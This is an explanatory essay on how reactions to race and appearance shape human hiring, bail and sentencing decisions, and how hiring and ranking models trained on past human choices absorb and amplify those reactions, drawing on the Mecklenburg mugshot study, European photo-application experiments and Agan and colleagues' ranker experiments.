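# Reactions to race and appearance in automated hiring and other decisions, and what they mean for bias audits

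## Two components of a decision about a person

Employers, judges and lenders make decisions about people whose future conduct they cannot observe. They rely on evidence, such as a work history or a test score, but also react to personal traits such as a face, a voice or a skin tone. Economists, psychologists and lawyers have studied those reactions in human decision makers for decades. Computer scientists took up the subject more recently, because employers now use software to rank and score applicants, and some of that software learns from past human judgments. Auditors check such software for bias, usually by comparing its results for different groups.

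Suppose a manager hiring for a sales job watches a recorded interview. The manager knows that the applicant sold similar equipment for four years, beat her quota in three of them and answered a question about pricing well. All of this bears on how much she will sell. The manager also sees that she has dark skin and braided hair, and feels slightly less at ease than with the previous applicant. Nothing in her sales record explains that unease. Her record alone would have earned her an 8 out of 10, but the manager's unease lowers the score to a 6. Someone who later reads the score can't tell that unease lowered it.

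Hoey and Chan (2022) claim in *A Novel Approach to Fairness in Automated Decision-Making using Affective Normalization* that any decision about a person has a rational component and an affective one. The rational component follows from the person's relevant characteristics, such as education. The affective component is how a population feels about giving that person the outcome. Visual features of race and gender, group membership and stereotypes can all influence that feeling.

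Hoey and Chan assume this and do not try to prove it. They want to measure the affective part with affect control theory, a sociological model of how people feel about events, and then divide it out. The premise is plausible for the manager above, but it may not cleanly separate the two components in every decision.

The visible traits that set off a reaction also differ from race as recorded on an application form. Skin tone, hair and facial shape vary a great deal within any racial group, so two applicants who tick the same box may get quite different reactions. Observers infer race from these traits, and Rose (2022) models decision makers who act on the race they perceive. Researchers who rely on race as coded in data can miss this inference.

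### Dislike, belief and mistaken belief

Economists had already divided discrimination in another way. Their oldest category is taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker introduced in 1957. In his encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker wrote that people have a taste for discrimination if they will forfeit income to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group. He measured the strength of their prejudice by how much they would forfeit. If a manager gives up $10,000 a year in profit by passing over a better salesperson from the group, the manager's taste is worth at least $10,000 a year.

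Kenneth Arrow's well-known objection to this theory was that competition should drive out prejudiced employers, because unprejudiced ones would hire the underpaid workers, earn more and take over the market. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes a later answer, which applies where workers must spend time searching for jobs. A few prejudiced employers then weaken the bargaining position of the whole disfavored group, so even unprejudiced firms can offer its members less. Becker had also pointed out that if something stops wages from falling, such as a minimum wage or an equal-pay law, an employer loses nothing by turning the group away. A choice between two equally good applicants at a fixed salary looks much like that case, because the manager can act on a mild unease without losing money.

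Statistical discrimination requires no dislike at all. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, defined it as using observable characteristics as a proxy for characteristics that matter to the outcome but that the decision maker cannot see. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, an employer sees a noisy signal of each worker's productivity, such as a test score, and also sees the worker's group. The employer's best estimate is a weighted average:

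estimated productivity = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance of productivity within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the signal's error. As the test becomes more precise, w approaches 1 and the group average has less effect on the employer's estimate. The employer relies more on the group average when the test is poor.

Suppose w is one half and two applicants both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. The employer estimates their productivity at 65 and 60. Equal averages do not remove the problem if the test is noisier for one group. Suppose both groups average 60, but w is one half for one group and one quarter for the group with the noisier test. Of two applicants who score 70, the employer now puts the first at 65 and the second at 62.5. Among low scorers, applicants from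 the noisier group get the higher estimates, so the average estimate is the same for both groups. This does little to help the noisier group in hiring, because a firm with few openings takes only the top of the list. Fang and Moro described a result by Cornell and Welch in which, as the number of applicants per job grows, the chance that the group with the more informative signals fills every position approaches one.

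Arrow's version, from 1973, starts with groups that do not differ. Employers expect fewer skilled workers in one group and so reward its members less for becoming skilled. Fewer of them then train, and the employers' belief becomes accurate partly because they held it.

These models assume that employers' beliefs about workers are accurate. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, studied what happens when they are not. Some participants acted as workers and answered a set of questions. Others acted as employers, who saw 20 worker profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each person. The profiles gave country, gender, age and filler such as favorite films, but nothing about performance. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had answered slightly more questions correctly, a difference that was not statistically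 significant. When the researchers asked employers about their beliefs, they found that employers expected Americans to do much worse. This mistaken belief explained most of the gap, which would usually be attributed to a taste for Indian workers because actual performance could not justify it. Any remaining preference was slightly against Indians.

The mistake is easy to make because different mixtures of dislike and belief can produce the same hiring decisions. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten economics journals and found that seven tested whether beliefs were accurate.

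Hoey and Chan's split does not match the economists' categories. Dislike belongs to the affective component. An accurate inference from group membership belongs to the rational one because it is evidence about the outcome, however unfair it is to the individual. But a false belief about a group does not clearly belong to either. The employers who underrated Americans had no good evidence, and they do not seem to have disliked Americans. This matters for Hoey and Chan's proposal because it treats a low estimate of someone's success as "real" when people show no bad feeling about hiring that person. The proposal would therefore count a mistaken belief as rational if the people who held it showed no such feeling.

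Feelings can also produce beliefs. A manager who dislikes a group may come to think its members are poor workers and sincerely report that belief. Bohren and colleagues proposed distinguishing such beliefs from simple mistakes by supplying accurate information and seeing whether behavior changes. People who were merely wrong should adjust, while people whose belief comes from a dislike probably will not. When the researchers told the employers in their study how each group had actually performed, the next ten wage offers moved in the direction that corrected the mistake. The test is good, but it requires knowing the true averages, which a company hiring for a real job seldom does.

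### When a feeling carries information

The main objection to separating feeling from reason is that feelings are not always errors. An interviewer may feel uneasy because an applicant spoke of former clients with contempt, and that unease could accurately reflect something a checklist would miss. Hoey and Chan warned against dismissing popular reactions as noise. They also gave the example of a dog-training business that hires few people who are afraid of dogs. Nobody finds that pattern jarring, so their method would leave it unchanged, which is right because a fear of dogs is relevant to the job.

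Other feelings, like a judge's disappointment over a football game, plainly have no such bearing because they carry no information about the defendant. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, recounts a study of juvenile court judges in Louisiana by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan. In the week after the Louisiana State University football team unexpectedly lost, judges imposed sentences 7% longer on average. The effect came only from judges who had been undergraduates at the university, and it was larger for Black defendants.

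So the useful question about a feeling is whether it bears on the outcome the decision should secure. In principle, an employer could check this by noting how interviewers felt about applicants with similar records, hiring them all and seeing whether the feeling predicts their work. The last step is difficult because if the manager who felt uneasy also writes the performance reviews, the unease will predict the reviews very well. Hoey and Chan conceded in a footnote that past records of success may themselves reflect bias, and that a group may do badly at work because of how colleagues treat its members.

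The sales job is a harder case when the records are accurate. Suppose customers in the territory buy more from white salespeople, and the manager neither dislikes Black applicants nor holds false beliefs about them. A forecast that includes the applicant's race will predict revenue better than one that leaves it out, so the customers' reaction counts as evidence if revenue is the outcome. The customers have what Becker called a taste for discrimination, and an employer who responds to it practices accurate statistical discrimination.

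US law does not accept this reasoning. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (*Title 42*, U.S. Code) forbids employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It makes an exception for a "bona fide occupational qualification," a trait reasonably necessary to the normal operation of a business, but only for religion, sex and national origin, not race or color. Courts have kept the exception narrow because, as Perkins (2025) explained, a broad one would nullify the ban on discrimination.

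In March 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, wrote that "client or customer preference is not a defense to race or color discrimination" (quoted in the National Law Review). The commission was writing about diversity programs, where a firm might match staff to clients by race, but the rule also applies when customers want a white salesperson.

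The sales job shows a limit of the two-component claim. The reaction does predict the outcome in this case, but whether an employer may act on it is a legal and moral question that prediction cannot settle, however accurate it is. One could keep the two components separate by redefining the outcome as how well the applicant sells, with the customers' prejudice held constant. That definition seems sensible, but it rests on a judgment about fairness and could not be derived from the sales figures.

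### The legal terms, and what an audit is

Race is a *protected attribute* in this setting, meaning that the law forbids basing the decision on it. A *proxy* is an unprotected input that carries information about a protected attribute. A surname or a home address can be a proxy.

*Disparate treatment* is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. An employer violates Title VII if race was a motivating factor in its decision, even if it had other reasons. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others and the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It does not require a discriminatory motive. A challenger can also win by showing that a suitable alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Business necessity is not a defense to a claim of intentional discrimination.

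The sales job can raise either kind of claim. A manager who rejects Black applicants to please customers commits disparate treatment. A manager who never considers race but ranks applicants by their commissions in earlier jobs may be using a proxy for the preferences of earlier customers, which would raise a question of disparate impact. Title VII also limits how employers can correct for this, since it forbids them to adjust scores on employment tests, or set different cutoffs, on the basis of race.

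A *bias audit* is a structured test of whether a decision system treats groups differently or selects them at different rates. Some audits compare selection rates, often using the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for how far one group's rate may fall below another's. Others use pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of race or sex, such as the name. According to the textbook chapter on testing, a pass should not be taken as proof that the system is fair.

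### How automated hiring works

Employers use many different software products at different stages of hiring. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites one count of more than 250 artificial intelligence tools for human resources, and an average of over 100 candidates per job posting. It divides hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation.

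During sourcing, software places job advertisements, extracts skills and experience from résumés and ranks candidates against the job description. Employers may use the same résumé scores in screening, when they cut the pool to a manageable size. Screening tools also include questionnaires, chatbots that ask basic questions, and games that estimate soft skills or identify applicants who play like current employees.

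Appearance enters automated hiring most directly through recorded video interviews. The applicant answers set questions on camera, with no interviewer present. A model then infers personality traits or a "hireability" score from visual features such as facial expressions, verbal features such as sentence length, and vocal features such as tone. The recording also contains a good deal of information about race and gender.

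People usually return at the selection stage to interview the remaining candidates, while software may check backgrounds or estimate what salary a candidate would accept. After hiring, employers use other tools to track performance and predict who will leave. Developers use these later records to train sourcing and screening models to predict outcomes such as how long an employee stays. A supervisor's stereotype can shorten an employee's stay, and the next screening model may learn from that departure.

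## How faces influence human evaluators

Many researchers still follow the psychologist Gordon Allport in defining prejudice as antipathy toward a group combined with an overgeneralized belief about its members. The antipathy is the affective part, and the belief, usually called a stereotype, is the cognitive part. *The process of racial discrimination* points out that prejudice and discrimination can each exist without the other. For example, a manager who feels uneasy with Black applicants might hire them anyway. So researchers who want to know whether feelings or beliefs matter more have to measure both and compare them with how people behave.

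Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken (2008) pooled 57 studies of racial attitudes and discrimination in *Legitimating racial discrimination*. Attitudes overall were moderately related to discrimination, but emotional prejudices were twice as closely related to it as stereotypes and other beliefs. Emotional prejudices predicted both observed and self-reported discrimination, while stereotypes and other beliefs predicted only self-reported discrimination.

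The result for observed behavior is more useful for hiring than the one for self-reports, because someone who has just agreed with a stereotype on a questionnaire may describe their own conduct to match. Beliefs would then be linked to self-reports even if they had little effect on conduct. Similarly, *(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them?* describes four studies in which emotions such as contempt and pity predicted people's tendency to help or harm a group better than stereotypes did.

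A correlation can't show that the feeling caused the act, though, and people with hostile feelings about a group usually have hostile beliefs about it too. In *Emotional relevance and prejudice*, an experiment on attitudes toward ethnic minorities, scores for feelings and beliefs had a correlation of 0.61. Feelings and beliefs correlated about equally with the behavioral part of the same questionnaire, at 0.60 and 0.57. Participants in whom the experimenters had induced disgust also scored higher on the scale for beliefs.

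So a feeling can change what people say they believe about a group, and part of what Talaska and colleagues counted as belief may have begun as feeling. Beliefs may also produce feelings, since someone who believes a group is dangerous will probably fear its members. The comparison by Talaska and colleagues shows whether belief or feeling better predicts discrimination, but not how much of it each one causes.

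These studies also concern attitudes toward whole groups, whereas an interviewer or a judge reacts to one person's face, which shows more than race.

### Predicting a judge's decision from a mug shot

A US judge must decide within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Hearings often last only a few minutes, so first impressions can strongly influence the decision. The judge may hear from police, lawyers and sometimes relatives, but the defendant usually says little.

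In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied these decisions using court records and mug shots from arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, between January 2017 and January 2020. They dropped unusable cases, which left 51,751 arrests. About 69% of the people arrested were Black. Judges jailed about 23% of everyone arrested.

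They then trained two models to predict the judge's decision. One used the charge, prior record, age and gender. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mug shot. They also combined the two predictions, and tested each model and the combination on 9,604 cases kept out of training. Neither model was meant to predict crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that a mug shot predicts the behavior of judges, and that reading criminality from faces is long-discredited phrenology.

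They measured accuracy in two ways. The first, known as AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen jailed defendant has a higher predicted risk of jail than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The combined model reached 0.780 and the photo alone reached 0.625, so the photo's share of the improvement over guessing was

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

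The second measure is R², the fraction of the variation in decisions that a model explains. It was 0.11 for both models together and 0.03 for the photo alone, which is 27.3% of the combined figure. This comparison is the source of the article's headline claim that the face accounts for a quarter to nearly half of the *predictable* variation.

Most of the variation was not predictable at all. An R² of 0.11 leaves 89% of it unexplained, and the photo accounts for about 3% of the total. But a predictor can explain little of the variation and still separate people who get very different treatment. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest photo-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. (The article's introduction has these two groups the wrong way round. Its later figures settle the matter, with an average predicted risk of 0.127 in the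 bottom quarter and 0.332 in the top one.)

### Known traits explain little of it

Ludwig and Mullainathan paid online workers to rate the mug shots, to check whether the network had simply rediscovered race or another trait that people already know they respond to. The workers scored skin tone on an 18-point scale. They also rated how trustworthy, dominant, attractive and competent each person looked, because earlier psychological research had found that these impressions affect how people judge others.

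Judges might also respond to something that people can sense but not name. Other workers therefore looked at pairs of mug shots matched on gender, race and age, and earned a bonus for correctly guessing which defendant the judge had jailed. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

Gender alone explained about 20% of the variation in the network's predictions, which were roughly 12 points higher for men than for women. Adding age, race, skin tone, the four impressions and the workers' guesses raised the share explained to only 22%.

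The remaining 78% could have been noise, so the researchers also tested whether the network's predictions still matched real decisions after controlling for all these traits. Without controls, a 10-point rise in the photo-based prediction went with a 7.0-point rise in the rate at which judges jailed people, compared with 6.2 points with every control included. Most of what the network used to predict these decisions was therefore neither race nor any other trait on the list.

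### Grooming and heavy faces

There is no simple list of what a neural network with millions of parameters relies on. Ludwig and Mullainathan got around this by producing pairs of artificial faces. They first trained an image generator on the mug shots to produce realistic photos of the same kind. Then they changed an artificial face in small steps, each of which raised or lowered the network's predicted chance of jail. In one example, the predicted chance was 13% at one end of the sequence and 41% at the other. The two end faces looked like versions of the same man.

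The method was tried first on age, because everyone can recognize it. Viewers who saw faces altered to look older picked the older one 97.8% of the time.

Fifty-four people each looked at 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face had the higher predicted risk of jail and learned the right answer after each guess. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked how the faces differed, nearly 40% mentioned grooming, saying the lower-risk face was tidier or cleaner. The researchers used outside viewers to avoid reading their own ideas into the pictures. A separate group then rated the real mug shots for grooming, and judges had jailed the better-groomed defendants less often.

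To find a second feature, the researchers retrained the network on jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, then repeated the procedure. This time about 22% of viewers described a wider, rounder or fuller face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced." Judges also jailed heavy-faced defendants less often.

The gaps for both features are larger than the gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes:

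| Groups compared | Difference in jailing rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarter by photo-based prediction | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarter | 7.0 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarter | 5.5 |
| Violent and nonviolent arrests | 4.8 |
| Darkest and lightest quarter by skin tone | 4.3 |

These are raw differences. When the researchers control for the other traits, the estimate for heavy faces hardly changes, but the estimate for grooming falls by about half and is then significant only at the 10% level. Poor measurement may be part of the reason, because two workers who rated the same photo for grooming agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14.

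The finding about grooming is also less new than the article suggests. When asked how judges decide, fifteen staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society mentioned race but no other aspect of appearance. But *Beauty is only skin deep* cites earlier work by Frazier and colleagues, who found that well-groomed, nicely dressed defendants were more likely to get bond. Judges told those researchers that they "eyeball" defendants and sometimes take appearance into account.

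The main result does not depend on grooming or heavy faces. Even with both included, known traits explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Race is part of a face's influence on these decisions, but it seems to have been a fairly small part in this county. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside another 19,009 cases and did not analyze them until the journal had accepted the article. Their main findings held in those cases too, although the cases came from the same county and the same three years.

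### Does appearance itself cause the decision?

A scruffy defendant may have other problems that worry a judge. The researchers controlled for several of these, including drug arrests and whether the person looked mentally ill or poor, and the two features still predicted decisions. The controls for mental illness and poverty are imperfect because workers judged both from the same mug shots.

A randomized experiment gives better evidence. Ludwig and Mullainathan altered artificial mug shots to vary how well-groomed or heavy-faced the person looked, and randomly assigned each a charge and a prior record. Participants saw the cases in pairs and chose which defendant they would jail. They tended to jail people with worse records, which suggests they took the task seriously. With the record held constant, they were also more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced.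 The effects were modest. Looking less groomed had the same effect as ranking 4 percentile points higher in predicted rearrest risk, and looking less heavy-faced had the same effect as ranking 6 points higher.

The participants looked at photographs, so they were not responding to a confident manner or a persuasive answer, two ways in which appearance might indirectly affect a real hearing. However, they weren't judges, and their decisions didn't send anyone to jail. Only a field experiment could show how much the features matter in court.

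### Evidence of risk, or error?

The judges' response to appearance could still be part of the rational component if appearance predicted rearrest, and to some extent it did. Among released defendants, a 10-point rise in the photo-based prediction went with a 6.1-point rise in the rearrest rate. The researchers therefore asked whether this relationship was enough to explain how strongly judges responded to the face.

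Their argument starts from how judges respond to risk in general. When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest rose by 10 points, the jailing rate rose by 6.1 points. When the photo-based prediction rose by 10 points, the jailing rate rose by 7.0 points. If judges cared about the face only as a sign of risk, then those 10 points of photo-based prediction would have to carry

10 × 0.6963 / 0.6103 = 11.4 points of rearrest risk

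They carried 6.1, a little over half of what was needed.

This calculation is incomplete because nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have been rearrested if released. To make up the difference, the face would have to be almost five times as informative about risk for jailed defendants as for released ones. Rearrest risk would then differ by 59 points between the top and bottom quarters of the photo-based prediction, compared with 7.8 points between people arrested for felonies and people arrested for misdemeanors.

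Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the pattern reflects errors by judges. Their caution is sensible, because a rearrest is partly a decision by a police officer, who may react to the same face, and because judges hear things in court that are missing from the data. Still, the gap is so large that any explanation other than judges' errors would need to be quite unusual.

The judges' errors could come from a dislike of unkempt people or from a mistaken belief that they skip their court dates, and this study did not measure how judges felt. The findings of Talaska and colleagues make it likely that feelings play some part, but that research examined attitudes toward racial groups and may not extend to untidy hair.

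### Skin tone and features within a racial group

Comparing outcomes by recorded race can miss a reaction to the visual features of race. Using a random sample of inmate records, Blair, Judd and Chapleau (2004) compared sentences with how Afrocentric each inmate's face looked, meaning how closely it resembled the features people regard as typically Black. In *The Influence of Afrocentric Facial Features in Criminal Sentencing*, they report that Black and white inmates with equivalent criminal histories had received roughly equivalent sentences, but that within each race, inmates with more Afrocentric features had received harsher ones. Sentences differed by as much as eight months between inmates with the most and least stereotypically Black faces.

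A comparison of Black and white averages would have found almost no difference and would have missed the white inmates who received longer sentences because of their features. The researchers suggest that judges apply stereotypes to features as well as to racial categories. A judge who takes care to treat Black and white defendants alike might not notice reacting to differences in features among Black defendants.

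The study is observational, and criminal history doesn't account for everything that affects a sentence. Later work in Oregon also looked at Black women. *Beyond Black and White* (2014), a master's thesis, examined Afrocentric features and sex in sentencing there. A journal version, *Complicating Race*, paired prison records of Black women and men with ratings of their facial features.

The Mecklenburg data contain a similar pattern, which Ludwig and Mullainathan report in a table but do not dwell on. With age and gender held constant, judges jailed Black defendants 1.4 percentage points less often than white defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers added skin tone, defendants at the darkest end of the scale were 10.6 percentage points more likely to be jailed than those at the lightest end. This estimate does not control for the charge or prior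 record, and race and skin tone overlap so much that it is hard to estimate their effects separately. Still, the results show how an analyst with data on race but not skin tone could conclude that there was no disparity.

Researchers disagree about which features cause people's reactions to Black faces. According to *What's in a face?*, some studies find that darker skin drives white participants' negative associations with these faces, others find that people use skin tone and facial features together, and still others find that each has a separate effect. A measure of skin tone alone may therefore miss part of what people react to.

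### Photographs on job applications

Sentencing records can't show how the same person would have been treated with a different face. Experiments with job applications come closer, because researchers can change the photo and keep the résumé the same. This is difficult in the United States, where employers don't normally receive photos, so researchers have to signal race through names, which also suggest culture and social class.

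*In Your Face* (Polavieja, Lancee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, where job applicants commonly attach a photo. The researchers sent 12,783 fictitious applications to real vacancies in six occupations, from cook to software developer. Every applicant was a young citizen of the country with parents born abroad. The researchers randomly varied the applicant's ancestry, mainly through the name, and racial appearance, through the photo.

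The photos showed 16 people, eight men and eight women, in four groups that the researchers called Black, Asian/Amerindian, Caucasian brown-skinned and white. About 7,500 people helped check that the faces were comparable in attractiveness, likeability and perceived competence. Without this check, an employer who preferred one photo might have been responding to a nicer smile. The check may also make the estimates conservative, because if raters tend to mark down darker faces, the darker faces that passed were probably more appealing in other ways.

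In Germany and the Netherlands, employers responded positively to 55% of applicants who looked white and to 44% of otherwise identical applicants who looked Black or Asian/Amerindian, according to Polavieja's own summary, *Visibly Discriminated* (2023). In Spain, the rates were 22% for white and 18% for Black applicants, a difference significant only at the 90% confidence level. Spanish employers did not clearly penalize the other two groups on appearance alone.

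Names and photos together had larger effects. The table compares results for applicants whose parents came from North Africa or the Middle East with results for white applicants of European ancestry.

| Applicant | Germany and Netherlands | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| European ancestry, white appearance | 56% | 24% |
| North African or Middle Eastern ancestry, white appearance | 49% | 20% |
| North African or Middle Eastern ancestry, Black appearance | 37% | 15.5% |

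In Germany and the Netherlands, ancestry alone lowered the rate by 7 points, and a Black appearance lowered it by another 12. Polavieja uses this result to argue against the common view that discrimination in Europe is mainly about religion and culture. The results support this argument for those two countries, at least at the stage where employers decide whom to contact. The experiment used only 16 faces, so peculiarities of individual photos could explain some of the difference, despite the checks. It also can't show whether employers disliked the darker faces or expected less from the people who had them.

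The results for Spain are more puzzling. Employers there gave their lowest response rate, 14.5%, to applicants of North African or Middle Eastern ancestry with the brown-skinned appearance. Yet many Spaniards with no immigrant background look like this, and Polavieja says it does them no harm. He suggests that the photo reinforces what the name has already signaled, much as a Mexican hat would on an applicant with a Mexican name. If he is right, whether a photo harms an applicant can depend on the name that accompanies it.

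## How models learn reactions from human choices

Developers train a hiring model on past cases. Each case pairs inputs, such as the words of a résumé or the pixels of a video, with a label, the outcome the model should predict. The label may be an interviewer's rating, a decision to hire or how long someone stayed. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as the inputs allow.

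If the label is a human rating, it already contains the evaluator's reaction. The sales manager's 6 combined a record worth 8 with unease that took off 2 points, and only the 6 reaches the training data. If the two components simply add, the best prediction for applicants who share the same inputs is

predicted rating = average rational component + average affective component

Some reactions even out in the second average. An interviewer's headache lowers the scores of everyone interviewed that day, but over thousands of applicants it hurts no group in particular. Unease about dark skin affects the same applicants every time, so the model can learn it from any input that carries information about skin color. The effect of football losses on the Louisiana judges only partly evens out. A model with no record of the games could not learn when the judges were disappointed, but the effect was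 larger for Black defendants, so a full year of sentences would still contain a small racial difference.

### Automatic choices

People do not always choose what they would want on reflection. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2023) applies this point to software that ranks posts, products or job applications by how likely a user is to choose them. Psychologists have found that automatic choices, made quickly and with little thought, tend to be more prejudiced than deliberate ones. A ranker trained on automatic choices should therefore be more biased than one trained on deliberate ones.

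Their model gives the chance that a user chooses an item:

P(choose) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g)))

Here u is the item's value to the user, and g is 1 if the item comes from someone in another group and 0 if it comes from someone in the user's own group. The bias b is larger for automatic choices than for deliberate ones.

Suppose a user values two items equally, with u = 1. The user chooses the own-group item with probability 0.73. The probability for the out-group item is 0.71 if the choice is deliberate (b = 0.1) and 0.65 if it is automatic (b = 0.4). In both cases, a ranker that sorts by how often people choose each item will put the own-group item first, even though the user values both equally.

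The formula works as intended only when u is positive. The bias shrinks u toward zero, so when u is negative it raises the chance of choosing the out-group item. With u = −1 and b = 0.4, the chances are 0.27 for the own-group item and 0.35 for the out-group item. Negative values are common, because people pass over most of what they see. In the researchers' first experiment, participants chose fewer than one in five of the movies they saw, which the formula can produce only with a negative u. Subtracting b·g from u, instead of multiplying, would fix the problem without changing the argument.

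Agan and colleagues call u the user's preference, but they acknowledge that deliberate choices can be prejudiced too. Their b is therefore narrower than the affective component. A manager who has thought it over and still does not want Black colleagues has a low u for Black applicants, and more time to decide would not change that.

### The movie experiments

The researchers tested the idea with movie recommendations. Participants recruited online browsed up to 42 movies, three at a time, each with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender, such as "Amanda A." They picked four and received a link to watch one. The names signaled race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to movies at random, so the quality of the movies could not explain a preference for some names over others.

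Some participants were told that they had five minutes and that this was not much time, and they saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others were told that they had 15 minutes and that this was plenty. A recommender counted as in-group if they shared the participant's race *or* gender. The first experiment had 981 participants with roughly the racial mix of the United States. The second had 753 white men, whose out-group was women with Black or Hispanic names.

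The researchers then trained one ranker on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried choices of 70% of the participants, and tested both on the choices of the rest. The table shows regression estimates of how much people and rankers favored the participants' own group.

| | Unhurried | Rushed | Difference | Difference significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people (percentage points) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 | Yes |
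| Experiment 1, ranker (places in the list) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Experiment 2, people (percentage points) | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | No |
| Experiment 2, ranker (places in the list) | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | Yes |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for people in the first experiment, 1.4 points unhurried and 3.1 rushed, with no explanation for the discrepancy. On either set of figures, their preference was significant at the 5% level only when they were rushed. That alone would not show that rushing made a difference, but the researchers also tested the difference directly and estimated it at 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4 points.

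The second experiment did not reproduce it. White men showed no significant preference in either condition, and the rushed group's preference was slightly smaller. The evidence that hurry makes these choices more biased is therefore fairly weak. The time pressure may have been too mild. In the first experiment, rushed participants spent 3.8 minutes on the task and unhurried ones 5.7, so even people with plenty of time did not deliberate for long.

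Agan (2025) has since registered two follow-up experiments, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, because the researchers did not know how fast people must go before their choices become automatic. Each experiment was to include 1,600 white men, with the rushed group limited to five minutes in one and one minute in the other. The registry listed no results as of March 2026. The planned samples can reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points, the size of the first experiment's estimate, but could easily miss a smaller one.

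### How averaging enlarges a small bias

The rankers' results in the second experiment are harder to explain. Both rankers placed own-group recommendations significantly higher, although the people whose choices trained them had shown no significant bias. The ranker trained on rushed choices was also more biased than the other, although rushed participants had not been more biased than unrushed ones.

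Part of the answer is that a ranker has much less information than a person does. Agan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which an item's click rate is the sum of four parts: a base of 0.5, a bonus of 0.01 if the item comes from the user's own group, a feature available to the ranker, and everything else. The standard deviation is 0.01 for the available feature and 0.05 for everything else.

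If one own-group item and one out-group item are drawn at random, the own-group item will have the higher actual click rate only about 56% of the time, because click rates vary far more from "everything else" than from the bonus of 0.01. The ranker has no information about everything else, so it predicts the average click rate for items with the same visible feature and the same group. If it does this perfectly, the own-group item will have the higher predicted click rate about 76% of the time, because the bonus is the same size but the predictions vary less.

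The same thing can happen to job applicants. Two people with similar résumés differ in many ways that an interviewer would notice but a résumé model can't. The model gives them nearly the same score, so a penalty of a tenth of a point may determine which of them ranks higher and, if the employer interviews only the top of the list, who gets an interview.

Averaging also spreads bias to people who would not otherwise encounter it. If a few recruiters mark down Black applicants and the developer pools all the recruiters' ratings, the model will predict a slightly lower rating for all Black applicants, including those who apply to a recruiter who doesn't mark them down. If recruiters mark down only some members of a group, and the inputs don't distinguish those members from the rest, the model will apply part of the penalty to the others too.

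However, averaging treats chance differences the same way. In simulated samples of 50 items, the average p-value for the difference between groups was 0.42 using clicks and 0.09 using predictions. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real one.) Agan and colleagues interpret the lower p-value as a better ability to detect bias. But the predictions came from a linear regression on the same clicks, with group as one of the inputs. In any such regression, the two groups' average predictions differ by exactly as much as their average clicks do, so the predictions contain no new evidence of bias. They also lack the scatter needed to judge how easily the difference could have arisen by chance, so the same test would often find a "significant" difference even if the true bonus were zero.

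This probably matters for the second experiment. The standard errors for the rankers reflect variation among the test cases, but each ranker learned from a single sample of people, and one trained on different people might have ranked the groups differently. The experiment shows that a ranker can disadvantage a group when its training data contain no clear bias, and the disadvantage to someone ranked near the bottom is the same whatever the cause. It does not show that the ranker uncovered a hidden bias in the participants.

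A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a biased list. The researchers recruited 757 more white men, rushed all of them, and showed them the movies either in random order or in the order given by the rushed ranker from the second experiment. That ranker placed own-group recommendations about eight places higher, roughly the same boost a movie got for being in the participant's favorite genre. Participants' preference for their own group was 3.5 percentage points larger with the ranked list than with the random one. They had also read that the list reflected what they would like most, which may have encouraged them to pick from the top. If recruiters behave similarly and their choices train the next version of the software, a bias could grow with each round.

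### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by comparing two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deciding more carefully whether to add a friend than whether to react to a post, so the researchers expected more bias in News Feed.

The researchers interviewed 662 American users over video calls. Each user shared their screen and rated the friends' posts among the first 60 items in their feed, from "can skip" to "definitely want to see." An interviewer noted the apparent race of each poster. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those from friends of the user's own race 1.2 places higher. Users' own ratings showed no clear preference for their own group. For People You May Know, which they checked with 436 of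 the users, the difference was 0.2 places in the other direction and not significant.

The researchers repeated the audit in India, with Hindus and Muslims as the groups. News Feed favored the user's own religion by 1.1 places. The estimate for People You May Know was only 0.15 places, but too imprecise to rule out a bias of 0.8.

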